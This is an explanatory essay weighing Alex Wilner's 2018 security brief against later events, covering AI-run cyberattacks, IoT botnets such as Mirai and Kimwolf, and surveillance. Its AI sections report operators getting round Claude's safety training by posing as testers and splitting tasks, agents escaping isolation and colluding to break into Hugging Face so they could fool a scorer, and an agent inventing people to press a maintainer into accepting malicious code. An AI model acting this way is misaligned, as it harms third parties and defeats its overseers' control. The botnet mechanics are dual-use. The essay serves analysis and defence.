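# Alex Wilner's "Cybersecurity and its discontents" (2018): its warnings about AI, connected devices and misinformation, and what followed

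## What the 2018 article claims and how its forecasts can be tested

Alex Wilner's *Cybersecurity and its discontents* (2018) is a policy brief about three security problems that were then emerging: artificial intelligence (AI), everyday objects connected to the internet, and false information online. It appeared in *International Journal*, a Canadian journal of world affairs (volume 73, issue 2, pages 308 to 316). This account of the brief is based on its six-sentence abstract. Points taken from Wilner's other writing are identified by the name of the work.

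Wilner is a political scientist at Carleton University in Ottawa. He mainly studies deterrence, or how a state can persuade an opponent that an attack will bring too much harm on the attacker or achieve too little. He has written and edited books on deterring terrorism, and has since applied the same questions to cyberspace and AI, including in a paper for NATO. According to Carleton University's *Alex S. Wilner*, he has taught more than 1,400 Canadian public servants strategic foresight since 2017. Strategic foresight is a set of methods for considering how the future might differ from what people expect. Before Carleton, he worked at Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight laboratory.

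### The four claims

Wilner writes that AI "challenges existing notions of security, human rights, and governance". This claim is very broad, and the term "AI" makes it broader. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) defines AI as the use of digital technology to build systems that can do tasks people commonly think require intelligence. In 2018 that mostly meant narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as recognising faces or playing Go. A reader of Wilner's abstract that year would more naturally have pictured such a system than the general-purpose models people argue about in 2026. These models can do many kinds of task on instruction, including writing text and code. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools.

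Wilner's claim about connected devices is narrower. He describes the Internet of Things (IoT) as billions of wireless objects, "from smart fridges to smart cars", tethered together, and writes that it "provides new means to distribute and conduct cyberattacks". A badly protected camera, for example, is a small computer with a permanent connection, and attackers who take one over often want to use the computer rather than see the pictures. A few thousand hijacked cameras make a botnet, a group of devices that one attacker controls remotely. The attacker can order them all to send requests to the same website at once. Each camera sends little traffic, but the combined traffic can stop the site from working. Flooding a website or network in this way is called a denial-of-service attack.

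Wilner writes that misinformation campaigns "leverage fabrications and mistruths for political and geostrategic gain". Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. Wilner uses the broader term but is describing disinformation, since a campaign that fabricates things for gain is deliberate. Such a campaign can use deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or audio recordings made with AI, but it can also use false text typed by a person.

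Wilner also claims that as technology changes how people think about cybersecurity, governments and societies will have to learn to respond in broader ways.

Most of the abstract's claims are in the present tense (AI *challenges*, campaigns *leverage*, the Internet of Things *provides*), and only the one about governments uses "will". Read strictly, most of the abstract describes 2018. It becomes a forecast because Wilner picked these problems, out of everything that was going wrong online, as the ones that belonged to the future. He could have picked others that the abstract leaves out, such as the theft of personal data or ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

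Wilner gives no date or probability by which to measure his forecasts. The only quantity in the abstract is the "billions" of objects, which is a count of devices, not attacks. Each claim has only a direction (more trouble, a wider response), so almost any movement in that direction would satisfy it.

Wilner has an answer to this complaint, though he gave it two years later and about foresight in general. Wilner (2020), in *Cyber Futures*, wrote that the point of foresight is to avoid strategic surprise and not to predict the future, "which is impossible". He sorted futures by how firmly one can speak of them, and gave an example of each for AI:

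- The expected future is the one that current trends lead to: security operations go on relying on human analysts.
- Probable futures are "likely": AI helps with the collection and analysis of intelligence.
- Possible futures "could" happen: AI directs military and security operations.
- Plausible futures "might" happen, even if they need technology that nobody has yet. Here Wilner imagined AI "haves" enslaving the "have-nots".

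This defence works well for a scenario but less well for the abstract, which makes flat statements without a "could" or "might". It seems fair to judge Wilner on the direction of his claims, but not on numbers he never gave.

### What officials already knew

The best official baseline is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2018* (2018). The Cyber Centre opened on 1 October 2018 as part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, and published the assessment, its first, on 6 December (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, news release, 2018). The assessment came out some months after the brief and includes information up to 15 October, but it is still a usable baseline because its main cases on devices and influence campaigns date from 2016 and 2017. If anything, it understates what the government knew, because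 the Centre's staff used only unclassified sources, even on subjects where they held classified information (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *How the National Cyber Threat Assessment came to be*, 2018).

Criminals were already exploiting connected devices two years before the article appeared. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in October 2016 they used thousands of poorly secured routers, baby monitors and cameras (the Mirai botnet) to knock some of the world's most popular websites offline. The Centre judged that attackers were "likely" moving their botnets from personal computers to devices like these.

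Influence campaigns were just as familiar. The assessment cites a study of more than 3 million archived tweets from accounts connected to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose accounts had also pushed divisive material before the 2016 US election. About 8,000 of the tweets, roughly a quarter of one percent, were on Canadian matters, such as the 2016 fire in Fort McMurray and the 2017 shooting at a Québec City mosque. Canada was a minor target, but the activity was real and public. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) had covered the subject a year before Wilner's brief. Its June 2017 report, *Cyber Threats To Canada's Democratic Process*, described adversaries spreading disinformation through traditional and social media to shape voters' opinions. According to the report, 13 percent of countries holding national elections that year had their democratic process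 targeted. At that point, CSE had not seen a foreign state use cyber capabilities to influence a Canadian election.

The wider government response was also under way. The 2018 budget, which the finance minister tabled on 27 February, included money for the Cyber Centre, according to Mondaq's *Federal Budget Allocates Significant Funds Towards Cybersecurity* (2018). The Government of Canada's *New Cyber Security Strategy bolsters cyber safety, innovation and prosperity* (2018) puts the new strategy's funding at $507.7 million over five years, including $155.2 million to create the centre. About two-fifths of the total went to the federal police, for a cybercrime coordination unit and more enforcement. So when Wilner wrote that governments would have to broaden their response, his own government had already budgeted for a considerably broader one. Much of the added money was for fighting crime,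 which his abstract does not single out.

AI is the exception. Wilner warned about it, but the 2018 assessment, the government's main public document on cyber threats, does not mention it. This may be partly because the Cyber Centre was mostly looking one year ahead.

Unlike Wilner, the officials attached dates and odds to their forecasts. On the assessment's scale, "likely" means about 60 percent and "very likely" about 80, with a warning that these figures are judgements, not statistics. One of its main findings is that Canadians were "very likely" to encounter malicious online influence activity in 2019. This forecast gives a year and a probability but not how much activity to expect, so a few hundred more Russian tweets about wildfires would have made it true. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2020* (2020) reported that much of what the centre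 had predicted in 2018 "has come to pass". That was probably correct but not very impressive, because a date and a percentage add little to a forecast of something that was already happening.

### A more specific forecast from the same year

Brundage and colleagues made a more useful kind of claim, one with a time limit. Their report came out in February 2018, a few months before the brief, and grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that was plausible within five years, which makes early 2023 a rough date for checking their claims.

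Brundage and colleagues also explained why AI should change phishing. In 2018, attackers had to choose between quantity and quality. Ordinary phishing sends the same deceptive message to a great many people. It seldom works on any one of them and is profitable only because it is so cheap. Spear phishing uses a message written for one victim, often in the name of a friend or colleague. It works better but takes skilled labour, because somebody has to choose the victim, research their contacts and write something believable. If software can do the research and the writing, attackers can send tailored messages in large numbers. This led Brundage and colleagues to predict three observable changes: more people able to mount such attacks, more attacks from each of them, and victims who would not previously have been worth the trouble.

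Some of the report's scenarios are concrete. In one, criminals in eastern Europe adopt AI methods for finding software flaws and build ransomware called WannaLaugh. It infects a vulnerable connected device on a wireless network and waits there for phones and laptops to join. Tens of millions of people pay 300 euros each to get their data back. Elsewhere, realistic fake videos show state leaders making inflammatory remarks they never made, and voters in swing districts receive disinformation written for them personally. Wilner's abstract lists AI, devices and misinformation side by side, while the WannaLaugh scenario describes how two of them would combine, with AI finding the flaws and connected devices spreading the ransomware.

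The scenarios are not full predictions either. Brundage and colleagues wrote that they were not "intended to be definitive forecasts" and that some might not prove technically possible within five years, and they gave no odds. The closest their report comes to a proper forecast is a survey of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within the next 12 months. But a described mechanism is very useful even without odds, because later readers can use it to work out which evidence would count.

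### Three tests

Wilner gives no mechanism for his claims, at least in the abstract, so the tests have to come from outside the article. Three tests can be applied to each later piece of evidence.

**Novelty.** If what a claim describes had already happened by mid-2018, the claim is more description than prediction. The claims about devices, misinformation and government response all do poorly on this test, for the reasons above. They can still be accurate, and an accurate description of the present can serve Wilner's stated aim of informing public debate, but it should not count as foresight.

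**Growth.** A threat may have grown since 2018 or changed in kind. Growth should be measured relative to a base, such as the number of connected devices. For example, if the number of devices and the number of attacks through them both double, there are more attacks, but each device is as dangerous as before. A threat has changed in kind if attackers can do something they previously could not, or if people who previously could not attack now can.

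**Cause.** Did the technology Wilner named cause the change? Threats can also get much worse through older technology. The Cyber Centre reported that by 2018 criminals with little skill could already rent ransomware as a service, so a later rise in ransomware would not require AI. The same assessment describes how Russian attackers reached control systems in the North American energy sector and could have disrupted power. They got in through suppliers, using relatively simple methods such as spear-phishing emails.

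The security part of the AI claim is a good test case; the parts about human rights and governance need their own evidence. The claim about cyberattacks passes the novelty test, because in February 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They did know of demonstrations by researchers, such as an automated system from the security company ZeroFox that wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests and got a high rate of clicks. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA had held a contest for programs that attack one another while defending themselves, and the winner did poorly against human experts. Many specialists expected AI cyberattacks, but nobody had publicly shown one, so warning of them at that time counts as a prediction.

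On growth, people now describe a change in kind. Komaitis (2026), in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, argues that a shortage of human skill used to limit even the most sophisticated attacks, and that AI is rapidly removing that limit. This is very close to what Brundage and colleagues expected, but it is an opinion piece, and a later opinion that agrees with a forecast is weak evidence for it. Testing the forecast requires records of actual incidents and measurements of what AI systems can do against real software.

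Showing that AI caused an outcome is the hardest part of testing these forecasts. Brundage and colleagues warned that it may be difficult to tell whether botnets and phishing campaigns rely on AI, human labour or simple automation. A fluent, well-researched phishing email could come from a model or from a criminal who writes well, so counting such emails will not settle the matter. Much stronger evidence would come from logs that show a model choosing and carrying out the steps of an attack, or from proof that the attacker could not have done the work by hand.

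## Artificial intelligence in cyberattack, defence and surveillance

Around the end of 2018, Wilner wrote a conference paper for NATO that cites the brief and discusses AI more fully. It covers surveillance, intelligence analysis and automated cyber defence. In each, a government uses AI for a limited task, such as picking a face out of a crowd, sorting intercepted messages or spotting an intruder on a network. Wilner considers this narrow AI the pressing matter and calls general AI, which would match people at almost any mental task, "the stuff of science fiction".

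Drawing on dozens of interviews with specialists, Wilner, Babb and Davis (2021) argued in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* that each use of AI prompts adversaries to develop a counter, which they summarised as "AI begets AI". For example, when the European Union used AI to intercept more people-smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers began sending out misleading mobile phone data to confuse it. Having to adapt is a burden on the smugglers, which is part of the purpose of deterrence, but it also makes them more sophisticated, so Wilner and colleagues thought the result could be called a success or a failure. They also described a dilemma for governments, which is that opponents must know about a capability to fear it, but the more they know, the more easily they can evade it.

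The point about adaptation is easier to test than any claim in the paper's abstract because it includes a mechanism. It is also fairly likely to be right, since burglars similarly adapted to alarms.

### Which parts of an intrusion AI can do

Breaking into a network involves a long series of mostly dull tasks. The attacker picks a target, maps its computers and looks for a flaw. Once inside, the attacker collects passwords, moves on to more valuable machines, copies data and works out which of it matters. Ordinary software has long done some of these tasks, such as scanning, but a skilled person had to read the results and decide what to try next. AI agents can now do much of the reading and deciding.

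Attackers and defenders do largely the same work to find a software flaw, which is a mistake in the code that lets an outsider do something the programmer did not intend. An AI model that detects the mistake can help an attacker exploit it or help the program's maintainer write a patch. Once users install the patch, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them.

In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured these skills in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any at that level. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first look to full takeover, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours.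 Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Ten attempts on a simulated network are a small sample, but they show one model carrying out a whole intrusion, which is much harder than completing any single stage.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed people using its Claude model to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got round Claude's safety training by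 claiming to work for security firms testing defences. They also used software to split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

Anthropic divides the work roughly as follows.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Mapping networks | Nearly all of it, on several targets at once | General direction |
| Finding and using a flaw | 1 to 4 hours of work in one example | 2 to 10 minutes to review and approve |
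| Collecting passwords and moving further in | Most of it | Approving access to sensitive systems |
| Copying and sorting data | 2 to 6 hours in one example | 5 to 20 minutes to review and approve |
| Keeping records of the attack | All of it | None |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but the operators made the most important decisions: whom to attack, when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and what to take.

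Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's account provides a kind of evidence that was missing in 2018, because the company can see what its own model was asked to do and what it did. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard. A simple script can be fast too, so it is more telling that Claude determined which stolen passwords opened which systems and identified which data had intelligence value. But Anthropic names no victims, gives no evidence for blaming China, and sells the product it recommends to defenders.

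Brundage and colleagues expected AI to bring more attackers and more attacks from each one. Anthropic describes the group behind the campaign as well-resourced, so the campaign supports only the second expectation. Anthropic's statement that less experienced groups can "now potentially" do the same is a forecast.

Canadian officials had started to worry about AI by this time, though they gave it limited prominence. The *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2024) puts AI first among five trends shaping the threat to Canada, after the Centre left it out in 2018. But none of its six key judgements mentions AI, and two are about ransomware and the online markets where criminals sell stolen data and ready-made hacking tools. The assessment uses information available up to September 2024, a year before the campaign against the 30 organisations, so its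 judgements describe the slow start of AI-assisted crime better than they describe the situation in 2026.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the espionage campaign, Claude did what its operators wanted, but in two incidents in July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations or people without being told to.

The larger incident began at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was testing models on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Some of the problems were unsolvable by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face,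 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any problem without solving it. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got the answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board at that stage joined in.

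OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found that its agents were responsible.

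Three independent investigators, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information. But they had over a thousand transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and wrote that they knew of no important redactions beyond those they marked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The agents were also running without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. The incident is therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary customer's chatbot will do, though it is much better evidence of what can go wrong inside a laboratory.

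The second incident happened at AISI itself. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

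AISI had deliberately left internet access on and misuse filters off, so the software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Those settings help explain the attacks, as do faulty instructions that in some runs led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, and in some runs it went after real targets even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

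In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulated form for AISI to test whether the model had taken it for a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Anthropic found much the same when it reviewed separate incidents involving its models, describing "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness" in pursuit of a task. It seems that confusion was part of the cause but does not excuse the behaviour.

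Neither of Wilner's texts from 2018 appears to have foreseen an AI attacking a stranger to pass a test. The phrase "challenges existing notions of security" is broad enough to include such an attack, along with nearly anything else. In the NATO paper's three main uses, AI is a tool that somebody directs. Wilner came closest in 2020, when he listed AI directing military and security operations as a possible future, but even then somebody would presumably have put the AI in charge.

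Wilner's division of AI into narrow and general probably made this harder to see. The agents of 2026 write code, persuade people and divide up work among themselves, so they are not narrow, but they did not have to match people at everything to cause trouble. Deterrence theory also fits them badly, since OpenAI had not decided to attack anyone. Better containment and monitoring would have helped far more than a threat of retaliation.

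### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Specialists disagreed about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace even before AI became a factor. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for the attacker's advantage and nine for the defender's, and asked how AI would alter each. He concluded that the subject has too many aspects for a single answer. One difficulty is that "balance" can refer to the cost of attacking, the damage done or the likelihood that anyone attacks, and these can change independently.

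The strongest argument that AI favours attackers is that failure does them little harm. An attacker needs only one success and can choose the victim and the moment. An agent that completes 3 intrusions in 10 may be good enough, because it can try another target after each failure. That success rate would be terrible for a defender, whose systems have to keep running and who cannot install patches that break the payroll. AI also multiplies the attempts one group can make. Lohn notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams or the best specialists, which means many of those attempts will reach people who are poorly placed to respond.

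Safety measures can put defenders at a further disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried to fight off OpenAI's agents with Anthropic's models, whose guardrails made them refuse much of the work. Its staff then switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For a while, the attacking models had fewer restrictions than the models Hugging Face first tried to use. This is an argument for giving known defenders special access.

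The strongest argument that defenders have the advantage is that they control their own systems. They can run the same models as attackers on their own software before anyone else sees it, with the full source code and no need to hide. A single patch can protect millions of users. Attackers have to get past every layer of defence without being noticed, which takes time. Defenders can also monitor their networks, and AI can read far more of the logs than people can. Anthropic caught the espionage campaign because the activity went on for so long, and then used Claude to analyse the data. At AISI, staff stopped every run within an hour of the security alert.

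Both of those defenders had skilled staff, though, and so did OpenAI, which failed to detect its own agents for about a week. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly people act on what AI finds. A large software company that checks its code with AI and sends out patches automatically may well be safer than it was in 2018, but a small clinic that installs the patch three months late is probably worse off, because AI can also help attackers find the flaw in the meantime. On this view, the gap between such organisations matters more than the average level of security, and nobody yet has good figures for either.

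The "AI begets AI" argument holds up fairly well here. Anthropic responded to the campaign by improving its detection systems, and it expects others to copy the attackers' techniques. This adaptation does not show whether attackers or defenders will win, and Wilner and colleagues did not say it would.

### Surveillance and the limits on governments

The clearest evidence for Wilner's claim about human rights comes from Xinjiang, the region in western China where many Uyghurs live. Wilner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the Chinese government had used predictive analytics there, along with facial recognition designed to identify people's ethnicity. They quoted a US official who called the result an "open-air prison".

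AI matters to surveillance because a city's cameras record far more than its police can watch. Facial recognition turns the recordings into a searchable list of who went where, and predictive software can then rank people for questioning. People can come under suspicion because they belong to an ethnic group or fit a pattern, before they have done anything. This seriously challenges the idea that the state needs a reason to investigate someone.

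The brief's warning about surveillance is less impressive as foresight, because Human Rights Watch had described predictive policing in Xinjiang in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* in February 2018, some months before the brief appeared. AI is also only part of the cause of the surveillance and detentions there, since officials decided whom to watch and detain. Surveillance of Uyghurs outside China still relies heavily on older methods. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes the use of spear-phishing emails to spy on Uyghurs, including some living in Canada.

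A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a better test of the claim about governance. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon's assurance that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

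Both sides have a reasonable argument. It is odd for a software supplier to decide what the military may do, because voters can't remove a supplier as they can a government. On the other hand, many limits on surveillance were practical, since no agency had enough staff to read everybody's messages, and the law may not have caught up with software that can. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, which a supplier of simpler equipment would hardly pose. The case does not show that the Pentagon used Claude to spy on Americans. Two courts struggled with the question of who sets the limits, which is close to what "challenges existing notions of governance" would mean in practice.

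### How the AI claim does on the three tests

The warning about cyberattack was a real prediction in 2018. There is also good evidence that AI drove the cases of 2025 and 2026, because records show models choosing and carrying out the steps. The kind of attack has clearly changed, since a few operators can now supervise intrusions into many organisations at once, and agents can start an attack that no person wanted. It is not clear how much the number of attacks involving AI has grown, because a handful of confirmed break-ins and two testing accidents are too few to estimate AI's share of the world's cybercrime, let alone compare it with 2018.

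Wilner's warning about human rights was not new, because the abuses in Xinjiang were already public. His warning about governance proved correct, but it was so general that it could hardly have been wrong. He was right to put AI on his list, but a reader who prepared in 2018 for the uses he described would have been ready for better cameras and faster analysts, not for 700 AI agents breaking into a company to find out how their test was marked.

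## Connected devices as a means of attack

Taking over a cheap camera requires far less skill than the AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026. Often the attacker only has to guess the factory password, which simple software can do. Attackers use this method to build botnets of hundreds of thousands of devices.

### How a botnet grows

The best-documented example is Mirai, the botnet behind the attacks of 2016. Its source code became public that September. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, combined the code with seven months of network measurements to work out how Mirai spread:

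1. An infected device contacts internet addresses more or less at random, looking for other devices that accept remote logins.
2. When one answers, the infected device tries 10 username and password pairs, which it picks from a list of 62.
3. If a pair works, it reports the address and password to the attacker's server. A separate program then logs in and installs Mirai.
4. The new device shuts down any rival malware, starts looking for victims of its own and waits for an order to attack.

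Each infected device helps to find others to infect, so growth is very fast at first. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. It then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 and later peaked at about 600,000.

The attack combines traffic from many devices. If 300,000 devices each send 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second, the target receives 30 million megabits, or 30 terabits, per second. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from such attacks, estimates that 100 megabits per second, the output of a single device in this example, is enough to overwhelm a server or website.

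Cheap devices stay vulnerable mainly because neither manufacturers nor buyers have much reason to fix them. Manufacturers have often given every unit of a model the same password, and many stop issuing security updates soon after the sale, if they issue any. Buyers rarely notice an infection because an infected camera still works, and the attack harms someone else. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the botnet could infect it again because the password had not changed.

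### From Mirai to Kimwolf

In September 2016, the Mirai botnet hit the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, with more than 0.6 terabits of traffic per second. The French hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than 1 terabit per second, then the largest on public record, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. In October, Mirai caused its best-known outages by flooding Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by name. A month later, a variant that exploited a flaw in home routers caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom.

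Mirai outlasted its original operators because anyone could copy the code, and it was still infecting devices in 2022, six years after it appeared. That year, CIRA, the organisation that runs Canada's .ca domain, found a surge of Mirai traffic inside the network of a Canadian critical infrastructure operator with many connected devices (CIRA, 2022). CIRA's president wrote that the attack could have disrupted the lives of millions of Canadians. CIRA sells the service that blocked the attack, and its estimate is hard to check because it did not name the operator.

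The biggest jump in attack size came in 2025. The record was 7.3 terabits per second in May, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, and 29.7 by the third quarter, according to *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025). The 29.7-terabit attack came from Aisuru, a botnet of an estimated 1 to 4 million devices. Distributors rented out parts of it for a few hundred to a few thousand US dollars. Aisuru's traffic was so heavy that it disrupted American internet providers it wasn't targeting.

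In November 2025 the botnet Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf launched an attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. The Hacker News (2026) reports that together they had taken over more than 2 million Android devices, mostly off-brand televisions.

Kimwolf's operators found a way past the home router, which normally stops strangers from contacting the devices behind it. Many cheap TV boxes contain hidden software that turns the owner's connection into a residential proxy, a relay that paying customers use to make their traffic appear to come from an ordinary household. According to a separate article in The Hacker News (2026), the operators exploited flaws in these proxy services to send commands to other devices on the same home network. The security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness in January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that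 several other botnets have since copied the method.

On 19 March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than 3 million devices, mostly things like video recorders, webcams and routers. In May police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that he faces charges in Canada and the United States for allegedly operating Kimwolf.

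The effect of the takedown is unclear. Cloudflare stopped about 130 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the takedown may be the reason for the third-quarter fall, but the timing makes this doubtful, since the takedown came in March and the number rose sixfold over the next three months. Some of these attacks may also not have come from hijacked devices. In the first half of the year, Cloudflare saw a shift towards "reflection", in which attackers send small requests in the victim's name to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim.

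A second company, NetScout, also saw a steep rise in the first half of 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*, reports that NetScout recorded a 1,286 percent increase in attacks above 1 terabit or 1 billion packets per second. Both companies sell protection against these attacks and see only part of the internet, so the fact that both saw a rise is more useful than either number. Mirai is still around. In August 2026 Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, about a fifth of the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

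The largest attacks have grown much faster than the botnets. If 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part in the 2016 attack on Krebs, each sent 2 or 3 megabits per second. In the 31.4-terabit attack, each of Kimwolf's 2 million devices would have sent about 16. These are rough averages, as a botnet rarely uses all its devices at once, but they suggest that faster home connections explain much of the growth. This is consistent with KrebsOnSecurity's report in October 2025 that most of Aisuru's attack traffic came from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon.

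### Hiding behind someone else's router

Hijacked devices can also help an attacker stay hidden. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malicious software from hundreds of American home and office routers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, had sent its traffic through them, so its intrusions into critical infrastructure seemed to come from ordinary American internet addresses. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models so old that the manufacturers no longer issued security updates for them.

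A hijacked router makes the attacker harder to identify, because the attack first traces back to a household or small business that did nothing wrong. In an interview for *Carleton researchers leading the way in cybersecurity and public safety research* (Burke, 2019), Wilner said that a victim who cannot identify the attacker cannot respond appropriately. For a scholar of deterrence, this problem may matter more than the floods of traffic.

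Attackers can now rent this kind of cover. Groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia used the residential proxy network IPIDEA to get into victims' systems and guess passwords, among other things, according to The Hacker News. Google disrupted the network in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Google, FBI Disrupt NetNut Residential Proxy Network Powered by Millions of Devices* describes a similar service that ran on more than 2 million smart TVs, streaming boxes and other Android devices, and whose customers included criminal and espionage groups. Renting out connections attracts less attention than flooding websites and can earn steadier money. Aisuru's operators had moved into this business by October 2025.

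### Fridges, cars and karaoke machines

Wilner's abstract gives smart fridges and smart cars as its examples of connected objects, but neither has been an important means of attack. Most devices in the large botnets are video recorders, webcams, routers and, more recently, TV boxes. The Kimwolf botnet also used digital photo frames. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of 1.3 million TV boxes, and KrebsOnSecurity reported that the action would probably also cut off more than 10 million other compromised systems, including healthcare devices and karaoke machines.

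The best-known case of a fridge being used in an attack is doubtful. In January 2014 the security company Proofpoint reported that at least one refrigerator had helped send a wave of spam. Symantec, a rival, traced the spam to infected Windows computers. Fridges are probably poor targets for hijacking because there are fewer of them than cameras, and they tend to come from large brands with a reputation to protect. They also usually sit behind a home router, although Kimwolf has made that a weaker defence.

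The danger to cars is real, but so far most of the evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations rather than large-scale criminal attacks. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away, over its mobile connection, and cut its transmission while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The car was the target in this demonstration, whereas Wilner's abstract describes connected objects as a means of attack. The risk still matters despite the small number of cases, because a hacked car could cause a death, which a hacked webcam is unlikely to do.

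### How many devices there are

Two Canadian forecasts from the time, neither of them Wilner's, were too high. Canada's 2018 cyber security strategy predicted more than 25 billion connected devices by 2020, and Burke wrote that there might be "as many as 75 billion" by 2025.

The market research firm IoT Analytics estimates that there were about 12 billion IoT devices in 2020 and 21 billion in 2025. Its count leaves out phones, tablets and computers, and Burke does not define "connected devices", so the figures may not cover the same things. The 2018 strategy's figure for 2020 was slightly too high if phones and computers are included, which brings the total to about 22 billion, but too high by a factor of two if they are not. Even with another 10 or 15 billion phones and computers, the 2025 total would be less than half of 75 billion.

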